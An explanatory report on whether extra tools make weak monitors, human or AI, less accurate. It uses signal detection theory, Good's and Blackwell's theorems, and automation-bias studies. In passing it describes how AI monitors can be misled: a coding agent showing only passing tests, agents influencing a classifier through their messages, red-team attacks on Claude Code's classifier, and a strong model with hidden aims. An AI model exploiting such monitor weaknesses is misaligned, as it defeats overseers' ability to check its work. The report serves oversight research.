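# Can more tools make a weak monitor less accurate?

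## What weak monitors, tools and monitoring accuracy are

A monitor is a person or model that judges whether something is wrong with another system's work. In AI oversight, the monitor is often less capable than the system it watches. The usual remedy is to give the monitor tools, such as a search engine, an alarm, an explanation, or a second opinion from another AI. These tools sometimes raise and sometimes lower the monitor's accuracy.

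Suppose a rater has to check one sentence from a chatbot's answer, about the year a bridge opened. At first the rater works alone with a web browser and marks the sentence accurate or inaccurate. Later the rater does the same job with a panel on the screen that shows an AI assistant's verdict, "Inaccurate". *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind at Google DeepMind, with paid online raters and 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, and the AI fact-checker behind the panel was right 87.7% of the time. The panel could therefore help, but the rater now has to judge both the sentence and the verdict, without knowing which verdicts are among the 12.3% that are wrong. Some versions of the panel made raters less accurate on the sentences that the assistant got wrong.

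### Why the watcher is often the weaker party

Part of the reason is that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, with no exemption for systems that outperform them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when they see a risk that calls for it.

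People are also slow, and they tire. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long relied on users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the drop in refusals over a session is what one would expect if people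 stopped reading the prompts.

Developers increasingly use models as monitors. A monitor that runs before every risky action has to be fast and cheap, so they have reason to choose a small one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than the Opus models of the same generation. Developers may also choose a weaker monitor because they trust it more. If a developer's strongest model had hidden aims, a copy of it used as the monitor might well share them. An older or smaller model that the developer has better reason to trust would then be safer, though usually weaker.

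### Two ways to be weak

A monitor can be weak at judging cases, meaning that it draws the wrong conclusion even when it has the relevant evidence. It can also be weak at using tools. Such a monitor would judge the evidence well enough if it had it, but it searches for the wrong thing, runs the test on the wrong input, or stops too soon.

Research on AI oversight mostly measures the ability to judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formalizes this by assigning a judge and two AI consultants each a capability, κ, which the same increasing function converts into accuracy on the question at hand. In what the paper treats as the usual case, the judge is less capable than either consultant (κ<sub>J</sub> < min(κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>)). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares capability by how many questions each model solves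 on its own, and in every pairing the debater solves more than the judge. A single number like this doesn't capture skill with tools, so two models could score alike on exam questions and differ greatly in how well they investigate.

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available, the monitor notices them, and the monitor interprets them correctly. Poor operation of tools mostly causes failures at the first step, because the monitor never gets the evidence, and poor judgement mostly causes them at the last. The testers who approved a dangerous command in plain view probably failed at the second step, through inattention, and a more capable person might have approved it just as fast.

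### Five sorts of tool and four stages of automation

In this report, a tool is anything added to a monitor's means of inspection. There are five kinds. Sources of evidence supply raw material such as search results, quotations, files and logs. Detectors turn material into a signal, such as an alarm, a suspicion score or a reading of a model's internal activity. Explanations describe how an answer came about or why it is right. Verdicts state a conclusion about the case. Means of running tests let the monitor create new evidence, for instance by executing code or questioning the model under inspection further. A single product can combine several kinds. For example, the fact-checking panel of Jain and colleagues could show search results, selected quotations, reasoning, judgements and a confidence score, in various combinations.

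In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They argued that automation changes what the human does and can create new coordination work.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment that illustrates the stages. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves stuck or leaked and sensors failed. One group had no aid. A second group had an aid that supported only analysis, by naming the fault. A third group's aid also supported the decision, by listing the right actions. The most automated aid also carried out those actions once the operator had confirmed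 them.

Sources of evidence belong to the first stage, detectors and most explanations to the second, and verdicts to the third. Tools for running tests are harder to place, because running a test is an action but its purpose is to acquire information. It is best to count them under the first stage and keep the fourth for tools that block, repair or report. Other tools also span stages. A search tool that picks out the three most telling quotations does some analysis, and a detector with a fixed alarm level makes part of the decision. The scheme does show how much of the judging remains with the monitor. For example, a rater given search results still has to decide whether the sentence is true, a step that a rater given a verdict can skip.

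### How to count a monitor's mistakes

A monitor that flags or passes each case can go wrong in two ways. Its hit rate, H, is the share of bad cases that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good cases that it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of all cases that are bad. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, depends on the three together:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

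Imagine a monitor that reviews 1,000 pieces of code, 100 of them faulty, first alone and then with a detector. The counts are invented.

| | Faulty pieces flagged (of 100) | Sound pieces flagged (of 900) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 45 | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 91.5% |
| With detector | 80 | 135 | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 84.5% |

With the detector, the monitor finds 20 more faults but raises 90 more false alarms, so its accuracy falls by seven points. A monitor that approved every case without reading it would score 90%, more than the monitor scores with the detector. Because accuracy would reward a judge that always gave the same answer, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mostly reports macro-F1, a score that gives the two possible verdicts equal weight however many cases fall under each.

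Changing the base rate can reverse the result. If half the pieces are faulty and the hit and false-alarm rates stay as in the table, accuracy is 77.5% alone and 82.5% with the detector, so the detector helps. With these rates, it raises accuracy only when more than a third of the pieces are faulty. Many experiments use an even split of good and bad cases, but bad cases are usually rare in ordinary use, so a tool that raises accuracy in an experiment may lower it in practice.

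The monitor in the table may not have become worse at telling faulty code from sound code. Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, separates that ability from the readiness to raise an alarm. Observed accuracy mixes the two, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains. In the theory's simplest model, every case produces some level of suspicion in the monitor. These levels vary around a low average for good cases and a higher average for bad cases, with the same spread around each. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion above which the monitor flags a case.

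The formula, which University of Birmingham teaching notes give in one line, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the monitor alone this is 0.253 − (−1.645), or 1.90, and with the detector it is 0.842 − (−1.036), or 1.88. Sensitivity has hardly moved. The threshold has: the usual measure of it, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], drops from 0.70 to 0.10, and a lower value means a monitor that is quicker to flag. (Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard guide to such calculations.)

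Something similar happened in an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half with a planted error. The experimenters varied how much detail the recommending system appeared to give about how it had checked its work. When the review excerpts did not name the restaurant, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account of checking to 0.70 with the most elaborate accounts. The hit rate stayed at 99% or above, but the false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges had become more suspicious but no less able to detect errors. Because there were so few misses, d′ depends heavily on a handful of cases, so the rise in false alarms is the more reliable finding.

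A designer can also set the threshold. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages: a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower check, with written reasoning, of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. Both stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The formula gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for the pair, so the second stage shifted the threshold and also made the classifier better at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones.

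Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but an overseer may consider one worse than the other. In the invented table, the detector is worth using if a missed fault is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues put the corresponding figure at about 15 for the detailed accounts in their experiment. A fall in accuracy is therefore a reason to look at both error rates before discarding a tool.

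### Three readings of "worse"

A tool makes a monitor less accurate if, with the same cases and budget, the monitor's accuracy with the tool is below its unaided baseline, meaning its accuracy without the tool. The cases must be the same because some are much harder than others. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the majority votes of unaided raters were right on 80.6% of all sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 about which the AI was least confident. The budget must be the same because a tool takes time to use. A monitor that spends ten minutes on a detector's output has ten minutes less for the code, and the comparison should include that loss.

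Added information can help or hurt a monitor, and it did both to Anthropic's classifier. The classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions when it could also read the agent's own messages and the output of the agent's tools. Its designers suspect that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision. After the evaluation company Apollo Research attacked the system, the designers gave the classifier more context about the code repository it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Both tests used bad cases, so they measured the hit rate but not false alarms.

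A monitor and tool together can do worse than the tool alone even when the tool has made the monitor more accurate, so this result doesn't answer the exact question, though it is often taken to. If a rater who is right 75% of the time rises to 80% with help from an assistant that is right 88% of the time, the pair does worse than the assistant alone, but the assistant has still helped the rater. Jain and colleagues note that human-AI teams often do worse than either party on its own, which covers the comparisons with both the tool and the monitor. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) covers only the comparison with the stronger party. It tested 48 pairs of models in which one reviewed the other's answers, and compared the results with the stronger model working alone. On held-out questions in mathematics and general knowledge, when the weaker model was the reviewer, the pair's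 score relative to the stronger model fell by about 1.5 points for each further ten points of difference in ability. This is a good reason to doubt that weak review improves a strong model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer would have judged better with less help. An overseer also can't always drop the monitor and keep the tool, since the tool may be a system that the monitor is there to check.

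The other weaker claim is that accuracy falls on the cases where the tool is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots who had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Automated aids increased the number of correct decisions when their information was right, but reduced performance below the unaided level when it was wrong. This tendency to follow a machine's advice is called automation bias. Whether it lowers overall accuracy depends on how often the tool is right and on the size of the gains and losses. Suppose a tool adds 10 points of accuracy where it is right and takes away 30 where it is wrong. If it is right in 80% of cases, the monitor gains 8 points and loses 6, a net gain of 2. If it is right in 70%, the monitor gains 7 and loses 9, a net loss of 2.

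Overall accuracy can also fall without any loss of accuracy on the cases where the tool is wrong. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the accounts of checking always argued for the recommendation shown. The judges still rejected bad recommendations. The entire fall came from good recommendations, which the judges rejected even though the account supported the right answer.

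## Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal judge

A judge that used evidence perfectly would never expect an extra tool to make it less accurate. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). So if a tool lowers a monitor's accuracy by more than bad luck would explain, the monitor must violate one of the proof's assumptions.

### Good's proof

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose someone wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many other facts about the race as well. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second probability when each is correct for the evidence it uses. Good replied that a rational person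 who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't.

The proof covers any choice between acts. For a monitor, the acts might be flagging a piece of code and passing it, and the hypotheses that the code is faulty and that it is sound. Let P(H) be the judge's probability for hypothesis H, and u(A, H) the value of act A if H is true. The judge can also make a free observation, such as running a detector, and P(E | H) is the probability of outcome E if H is true. For each act and outcome, define

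f(A, E) = Σ<sub>H</sub> P(H) × P(E | H) × u(A, H)

This is the part of act A's expected value that comes from the cases where the outcome is E. A judge who doesn't look has to choose one act for all outcomes, and can expect max<sub>A</sub> Σ<sub>E</sub> f(A, E). A judge who looks first can choose the best act for each outcome separately, and can expect Σ<sub>E</sub> max<sub>A</sub> f(A, E). The second quantity is never smaller:

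Σ<sub>E</sub> max<sub>A</sub> f(A, E) ≥ max<sub>A</sub> Σ<sub>E</sub> f(A, E)

This holds because the judge who looks could still choose the same act after every outcome, and would then get exactly the right-hand side. Looking brings a positive expected gain unless one act is best whatever the outcome. The judge who looks has to find the act with the highest f(A, E). Updating to P(H | E) by Bayes' rule does this, since it divides all the values of f for that outcome by the same number, P(E), so the same act stays highest. The result applies to accuracy when u is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one.

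Torsell gives the example of a bag of coins that are fair on average, although red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. If there are no other colours, 40% of the coins must be red. Someone who guesses each flip without seeing the coin is right half the time. Someone who sees the colour guesses heads for red and tails for blue, and is right 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 70% = 74% of the time.

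The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931. One version assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, in which case a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much as a less-informed one. Good's proof doesn't need this assumption, but it shows only that the judge will *expect* to gain. A bettor who mixed up the two colours would expect to gain from seeing the coins, but would guess right 26% of the time.

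An ideal judge in Good's sense can have low accuracy. A monitor that is right only 55% of the time qualifies if it gives the right weight to its own judgment and to its tools. Low accuracy alone therefore does not make a tool harmful. The theorem also allows a tool to make an ideal judge do worse on particular cases. If a monitor that is right 75% of the time rightly follows a tool that is right 90% of the time, it will be wrong whenever the tool is, including on many cases that it would have judged correctly alone. The pilots who did worse when their aid was wrong could therefore have been using it sensibly.

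### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

Good compared looking at evidence with not looking at it. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), an experiment is anything whose results have different probabilities under different hypotheses, so a detector counts as one. One experiment is more informative than another if anyone using it can do at least as well as with the other, no matter what the decision is or how bad each mistake would be.

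Blackwell connected this to a simpler test. One experiment is *sufficient* for another if someone with only the first result could imitate the second by adding noise or discarding detail. A detector that shows a suspicion score from 0 to 100 is sufficient for a version that shows only a red or green light, because anyone can turn the score into a colour. The light is not sufficient for the score, because the colour doesn't reveal the exact number. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that with two hypotheses the converse also holds. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extends the equivalence to the general case.

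Many pairs of tools cannot be ranked. One example is the invented code reviewer in the earlier table, used alone and with the detector. If half the code is faulty, code that the reviewer flags when working alone has a 92% chance of being faulty, and code it passes has a 30% chance. With the detector, these figures are 84% and 19%. Under Blackwell's condition, one yes-or-no experiment is better than another only if it gives at least as strong evidence in both directions. Here the reviewer's flags are stronger evidence without the detector, but its passes are stronger evidence with it. Neither setup ranks above the other, so the choice depends on the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is.

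A monitor's own evidence combined with a tool's output always ranks at least as high as that evidence alone, because discarding the output leaves the original evidence. This is not guaranteed if the output replaces the monitor's own evidence.

### A monitor at 75% and a tool at 60%

Suppose that half the cases a monitor judges are faulty and half are sound. The monitor is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case, and a tool is right 60% of the time on both. Their errors are independent.

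| | Share of cases | Monitor keeps its own verdict | Monitor follows the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | right | right |
| Only the monitor right | 30% | right | wrong |
| Only the tool right | 15% | wrong | right |
| Both wrong | 10% | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 60% |

The monitor and the tool disagree in 45% of cases, and the monitor is right in two thirds of these. An ideal judge therefore keeps its own verdict whenever they disagree, and its accuracy stays at 75%. A judge who believes that the tool is 90% reliable thinks the tool is three times as likely as the monitor to be right when they disagree. It always follows the tool and expects to be right 90% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 60%.

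Overestimating the tool does harm only if the judge comes to think the tool more reliable than itself, because it then follows the tool when they disagree. Believing that the tool is right 70% of the time does no harm, but believing 76% lowers the judge's accuracy by the full 15 points. A monitor can also lose accuracy by underestimating itself. If it knew the tool's true reliability but thought itself right only 55% of the time, it would still follow the tool, and its accuracy would fall to 60%.

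The tool is somewhat useful to the ideal judge even though accuracy stays at 75%. The monitor is right 82% of the time when it agrees with the tool and 67% when it disagrees. If the monitor could refer doubtful cases to a stronger reviewer, disagreement would help it choose which ones. Accuracy could also rise if the monitor knew which of its verdicts were less reliable. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 55% on the rest, which still averages 75%. It would reach 77.5% overall by following the tool only on the harder half.

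### What the proof takes for granted

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general statement and examines the proof's assumptions. Six of them matter most for monitors.

The judge must know how reliable the tool is and change its mind by the right amount. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows how overreaction can make evidence worse than none. Restated for code review, the paper's example has a judge who gains 20 by approving sound code, loses 30 by approving faulty code, and gets 0 by rejecting, so it should approve only if the chance that the code is sound is above 60%. That chance starts at 50%. An unfavourable report proves a fault, and a favourable one should raise the chance to 56%, which is still too low to approve. A judge who overreacts and puts it at 62.5% approves the code. Favourable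 reports come in eight cases out of nine, so this judge loses about 1.7 per piece on average, whereas without the tool it would have rejected everything and lost nothing.

Too little trust does less damage. Whitmeyer reports from earlier work that a judge who moves only part of the way from its starting belief to the correct one never does worse than with no evidence, but it can do worse with more evidence than with less. Suppose one tool gives three equally common reports, after which the correct chances that the code is sound are 0, 62.5% and 87.5%. A judge who moves halfway approves only after the last report and gains 4.6 on average. If a coarser tool merged the two favourable reports into one, the correct chance after that report would be 75%. The same judge would then approve in both cases and gain 5 on average. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort correct beliefs in the same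 way whatever their source, only Bayes' rule avoids all such losses while still letting the judge benefit from extra information. In a monitor, misplaced trust appears as over-reliance or under-reliance, which experimenters have measured in people.

Good's conclusion also holds only, in words that Torsell quotes, "provided that the cost is negligible", and for a monitor that cost includes the time and attention spent on reading and reasoning. A monitor that runs out of either may judge cases late in its queue worse than it would have without the tool. According to Wheeler, Bayesian lore treats every apparent exception to Good's principle as a hidden cost of learning. That is a reasonable way to save the principle, but an overseer deciding whether to install a detector still has to find out how large the cost is.

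Good's judge is given the outcome of the observation, whereas a real monitor often has to produce it. For example, suppose a search tool, used competently, finds 80% of faults and never raises a false alarm. If half the code is faulty, an empty result leaves a 17% chance of a fault. A monitor that searches for the wrong things and would find only 10% of faults should still put the chance at 47% after an empty result. If it allows for its poor searching, it wastes time but loses little else, whereas if it treats its empty result as the result of a competent search, it will confidently pass faulty code.

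Good's proof also assumes that gathering information changes neither the facts nor the options. Testing can violate this assumption. In *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but uses it up by lighting it to check. Similarly, a monitor that runs a suspicious script to see what it does may let the script delete the logs.

New evidence must add to the old checks rather than replace them. In the worked example, if the monitor stopped reading the code and copied the tool's verdict, its accuracy would fall to 60%, even if it knew exactly how reliable the tool was. This is a risk for AI agents as much as for people, and it is hard to see from the outside because the monitor appears to have more evidence than before. One sign would be the monitor opening fewer files or asking fewer questions of its own once it had the tool.

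Evidence that an interested party has selected should be interpreted differently from evidence that arrives at random. Suppose that half the code is faulty, and that sound code passes any given test 95% of the time and faulty code 50%, independently for each test. Three passes on randomly chosen tests raise the chance that the code is sound to 87%. But if a coding agent ran ten tests and showed the monitor three that passed, the chance is only 51%, because faulty code would pass at least three of the ten about 95% of the time. An ideal judge who knew about the selection would use the lower figure and be no worse off. A monitor that treated the three tests as randomly chosen would approve far too much code. Whitmeyer cites a related finding that an ill-intentioned informant can always exploit a judge who overreacts but never one who underreacts.

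### Why not just ignore the tool?

Good's proof that an informed judge can do no worse depends on the judge's option to ignore the information. A monitor can protect itself this way only if it knows when to ignore its tools, and the judge who believes that the tool is 90% reliable sees no reason to ignore it. Always ignoring tools would not solve the problem, because if the tool really were 90% reliable, ignoring it would lower the judge's accuracy by 15 points. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the assistant was in fact right more often than the raters were.

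A monitor may be able to estimate an unfamiliar tool's accuracy only as a range, say 55% to 90%. In the worked example, the monitor should follow the tool if its accuracy is above 75% and ignore it otherwise. The range includes 75%, so it doesn't settle which to do. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible theories of how they should decide. The result depends partly on how such an agent plans a sequence of choices, which is disputed.

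Ignoring only weak evidence usually works better. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) models an agent that cannot store an exact probability, only one of a limited number of mental states. Discarding weak evidence helps this agent in most problems but hurts it in some. For example, suppose that a monitor keeps a suspicion level from 1 to 5, and that most of the strong evidence looks suspicious whether the code is faulty or sound. If the monitor ignores weak evidence, the level will stay at 5 in both cases and do little to distinguish them. The noise from weak evidence can move the level off 5 more often for sound code than for faulty code, which makes the level informative again.

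A monitor usually has to use some attention reading a tool's output to find out whether the output deserves attention. Good treated even evidence already in hand as a record, and consulting the record as a further observation, so the calculation should include this attention even when the panel is already on the screen. Economic models of attention can leave it out. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) models a drug company that decides how much research to publish and a doctor who decides how much of it to read. In the model, only the papers she reads take up her attention, whereas a real doctor would also need time to work out which papers to skip.

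What a monitor has read may also keep influencing it. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem assumes very little except that a judge trusts its own future beliefs. If the judge supposes that it will later be 80% sure of a fault, it must now consider a fault 80% likely on that supposition. A monitor that knows it is swayed by confident wording can't have this trust, and it may be right to refuse extra information.

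Even if ignoring information took no effort, accuracy could fall. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a principal who cares only about the quality of an agent's decisions, and a rational agent who also cares about effort. Giving the agent all the information is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue. With several issues, the principal can improve decisions by withholding some information, so that the agent attends to the rest. For example, a reviewer who must check code for both crashes and security holes might spend its effort on an easy crash report and look less hard at security. This is a sensible trade between accuracy and effort for the reviewer, but it leaves an overseer who wants accuracy worse off.

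The overseer can withhold a tool so that the monitor doesn't have to ignore it. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) works out what a principal should withhold in a simpler version of the model. Withholding the tool saves the monitor's attention, but the overseer then needs to know how that particular monitor would have used it, and the theorem doesn't provide this information.

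## When following a tool's verdict lowers accuracy

The simplest tool to analyse answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code is faulty. A monitor that already has its own answer only has to decide what to do when the tool disagrees. Whether the tool helps depends on how often each is right and how readily the monitor defers to the tool.

### The condition for harm

Let h be the monitor's accuracy when it works alone and r the tool's accuracy, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two agree, the monitor keeps its answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because the question has only two answers. In a share r(1 − h) of all cases only the tool is right, and the monitor corrects a mistake if it switches to the tool's answer. Call the probability of that switch c. In a share (1 − r)h of cases only the monitor is right, and switching spoils a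 correct answer. Call the probability of that switch w. Then

aided accuracy = h + r(1 − h)c − (1 − r)hw

The tool lowers accuracy when the monitor spoils more answers than it corrects, which happens when

w/c > [r/(1 − r)] / [h/(1 − h)]

The right-hand side is the tool's odds of being right divided by the monitor's odds.

In the earlier example, the monitor is right 75% of the time and the tool 60%. Their odds of being right are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the ratio of the tool's odds to the monitor's is one half. The tool lowers accuracy unless the monitor is at least twice as likely to switch when the tool is right as when it is wrong. If the monitor switches in half of all disagreements, regardless of which is right, then c and w are both 0.5. Switching then corrects the monitor's answer in 7.5% of cases and makes a right answer wrong in 15%, so its accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%.

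Discernment is a monitor's ability to follow a tool more often when the tool is right than when it is wrong. Without discernment, c equals w and the formula simplifies to h + c(r − h), which lies between the monitor's accuracy and the tool's. The monitor therefore gains from a more accurate tool and loses from a less accurate one. With enough discernment, it can gain even from a less accurate tool. For example, if c is 0.8 and w is 0.3, the tool that is right 60% of the time raises the monitor's accuracy from 75% to 78%.

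A tool that is more accurate than the monitor rarely lowers average accuracy. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI's odds of being right were about 2.4 times those of the unaided raters. If their errors were independent, raters would have had to give in to wrong verdicts more than 2.4 times as readily as to right ones for the verdicts to lower their accuracy overall. That could happen if a tool argued more persuasively when it was wrong, but a monitor that merely trusted the tool too much would still become more accurate.

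### When the monitor and the tool make the same mistakes

Errors are seldom independent, because a case that is hard for the monitor is often hard for the tool too. Whether or not errors are independent, the tool lowers accuracy when w/c exceeds the share of cases where only the tool is right divided by the share where only the monitor is right. The table compares independent and overlapping errors for the same monitor and tool.

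| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 55% |
| Only the monitor right | 30% | 20% |
| Only the tool right | 15% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Aided accuracy if c = w = 0.5 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Aided accuracy if c = 0.8 and w = 0.3 | 78% | 73% |

Overlap between the monitor's errors and the tool's makes no difference to a monitor without discernment, because the gap between the two kinds of disagreement always equals the gap in accuracy, here 15 points. For a discerning monitor, the same habits that gained three points when errors were independent now lose two, because the tool can correct few of the monitor's mistakes. If the tool is more accurate than the monitor, overlap makes harm less likely but also leaves less to gain.

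Overlap also lowers the monitor's accuracy when the tool agrees with it, from 82% to 73%. That is slightly below the monitor's average accuracy, so the tool's agreement should not raise the monitor's confidence.

### How reliable an alarm has to be

Under this condition, no single level of reliability separates useful tools from harmful ones, because the threshold depends on the monitor's own accuracy and discernment. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have still looked for a typical threshold. Wickens and Dixon (2007) gathered 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect automated aid and people without one. They counted 20 studies as the source of these comparisons, while Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) counted 16 in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In all the comparisons, participants could see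 the raw data and had reason to know that the aid could err.

Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, though a few comparisons scored +2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores as a function of the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), below which an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

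Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead of scores, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. More reliable aids again helped more, and the crossing point was similar, at 0.65. But the confidence interval now ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm, and both came from one research group and used similar flight simulations. The finding that reliability matters has therefore held up better than the 0.70 figure, which is best read as an average over a small and mixed set of tasks. In one visual search experiment, for instance, people did far better with an aid that was right only 67% of the time.

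The figure is also hard to apply because it depends on which cases count. Rein and colleagues examined whether an alarm that warns air traffic controllers of converging aircraft was reliable enough. The alarm was well above the threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no warning, and below it when they counted none of those pairs. A detector for rare faults in code would raise the same problem.

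An experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, shows an unreliable alarm doing harm in another way. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Three of the four groups had an alarm for the failures. One alarm was perfect and two were 60% reliable, with errors that were mostly false alarms in one case and mostly misses in the other. When the pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. When they were busy inspecting a target, the results were very different:

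| Alarm | Failures detected under high workload |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Perfect | 100% |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% |

The alarm prone to false alarms missed only one failure in ten, so most of the failures its users overlooked were ones it had signaled. These pilots took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alarm. They had stopped taking the alarm seriously, yet they also missed failures that pilots without an alarm found on their own. The formula above doesn't cover this kind of harm because it holds the monitor's own accuracy fixed. The groups were small and each pilot met only ten failures, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the drop.

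### Why people keep using a poor aid

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that operators followed an aid blindly less often, and checked its output more often, when its alarms and its silences were less trustworthy. But people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 0.75, even where they would do better to ignore it, according to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*.

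Part of the explanation is that checking takes attention. Participants in Schuler's experiments had to keep a cursor on target while they looked for threats in images, and they gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to track better. That tradeoff is reasonable for someone whose score depends on both tasks.

*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) lists several other reasons psychologists have proposed for people following a computer's verdict. People take shortcuts when a machine offers them. They put in less effort when they share a task, and they may treat the computer as a member of the team. They also tend to defer to authority, which a computer can seem to have. The article describes pilots in a flight simulation who received a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they could have checked five other indicators.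 Afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and neglect contrary evidence, produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine hasn't reported it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For a monitor, errors of omission lower the hit rate, and acting on a false alarm raises the false-alarm rate.

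*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the standard experiment. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a circle on target with a joystick and pressing buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was correct 88 times, failed to announce an event six times, and was wrong six times.

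The published abstract emphasizes that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. *Automation*, Skitka's fuller report to NASA, shows that they did so only when the aid failed. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for wrong instructions is calculated as the total minus the other two rows.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
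| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid's instruction wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, compared with 3% for participants without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. But the aid was wrong so rarely that its users still gave five more correct responses in total than participants without it.

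The results fit the condition for harm quite well. When the aid was correct, its users avoided about 69% of the mistakes that the unaided group made (taken as c). When it failed, they lost about 52% of the correct responses that the unaided group gave (taken as w). This makes w/c about 0.76, and the aid would have done net harm only if w/c had been above about 1.4. If the students had relied in the same way on an aid that was right less than 80% of the time, they would have done worse with it than without it. That threshold is well above Wickens and Dixon's 70%, though people might have been more careful with a worse aid.

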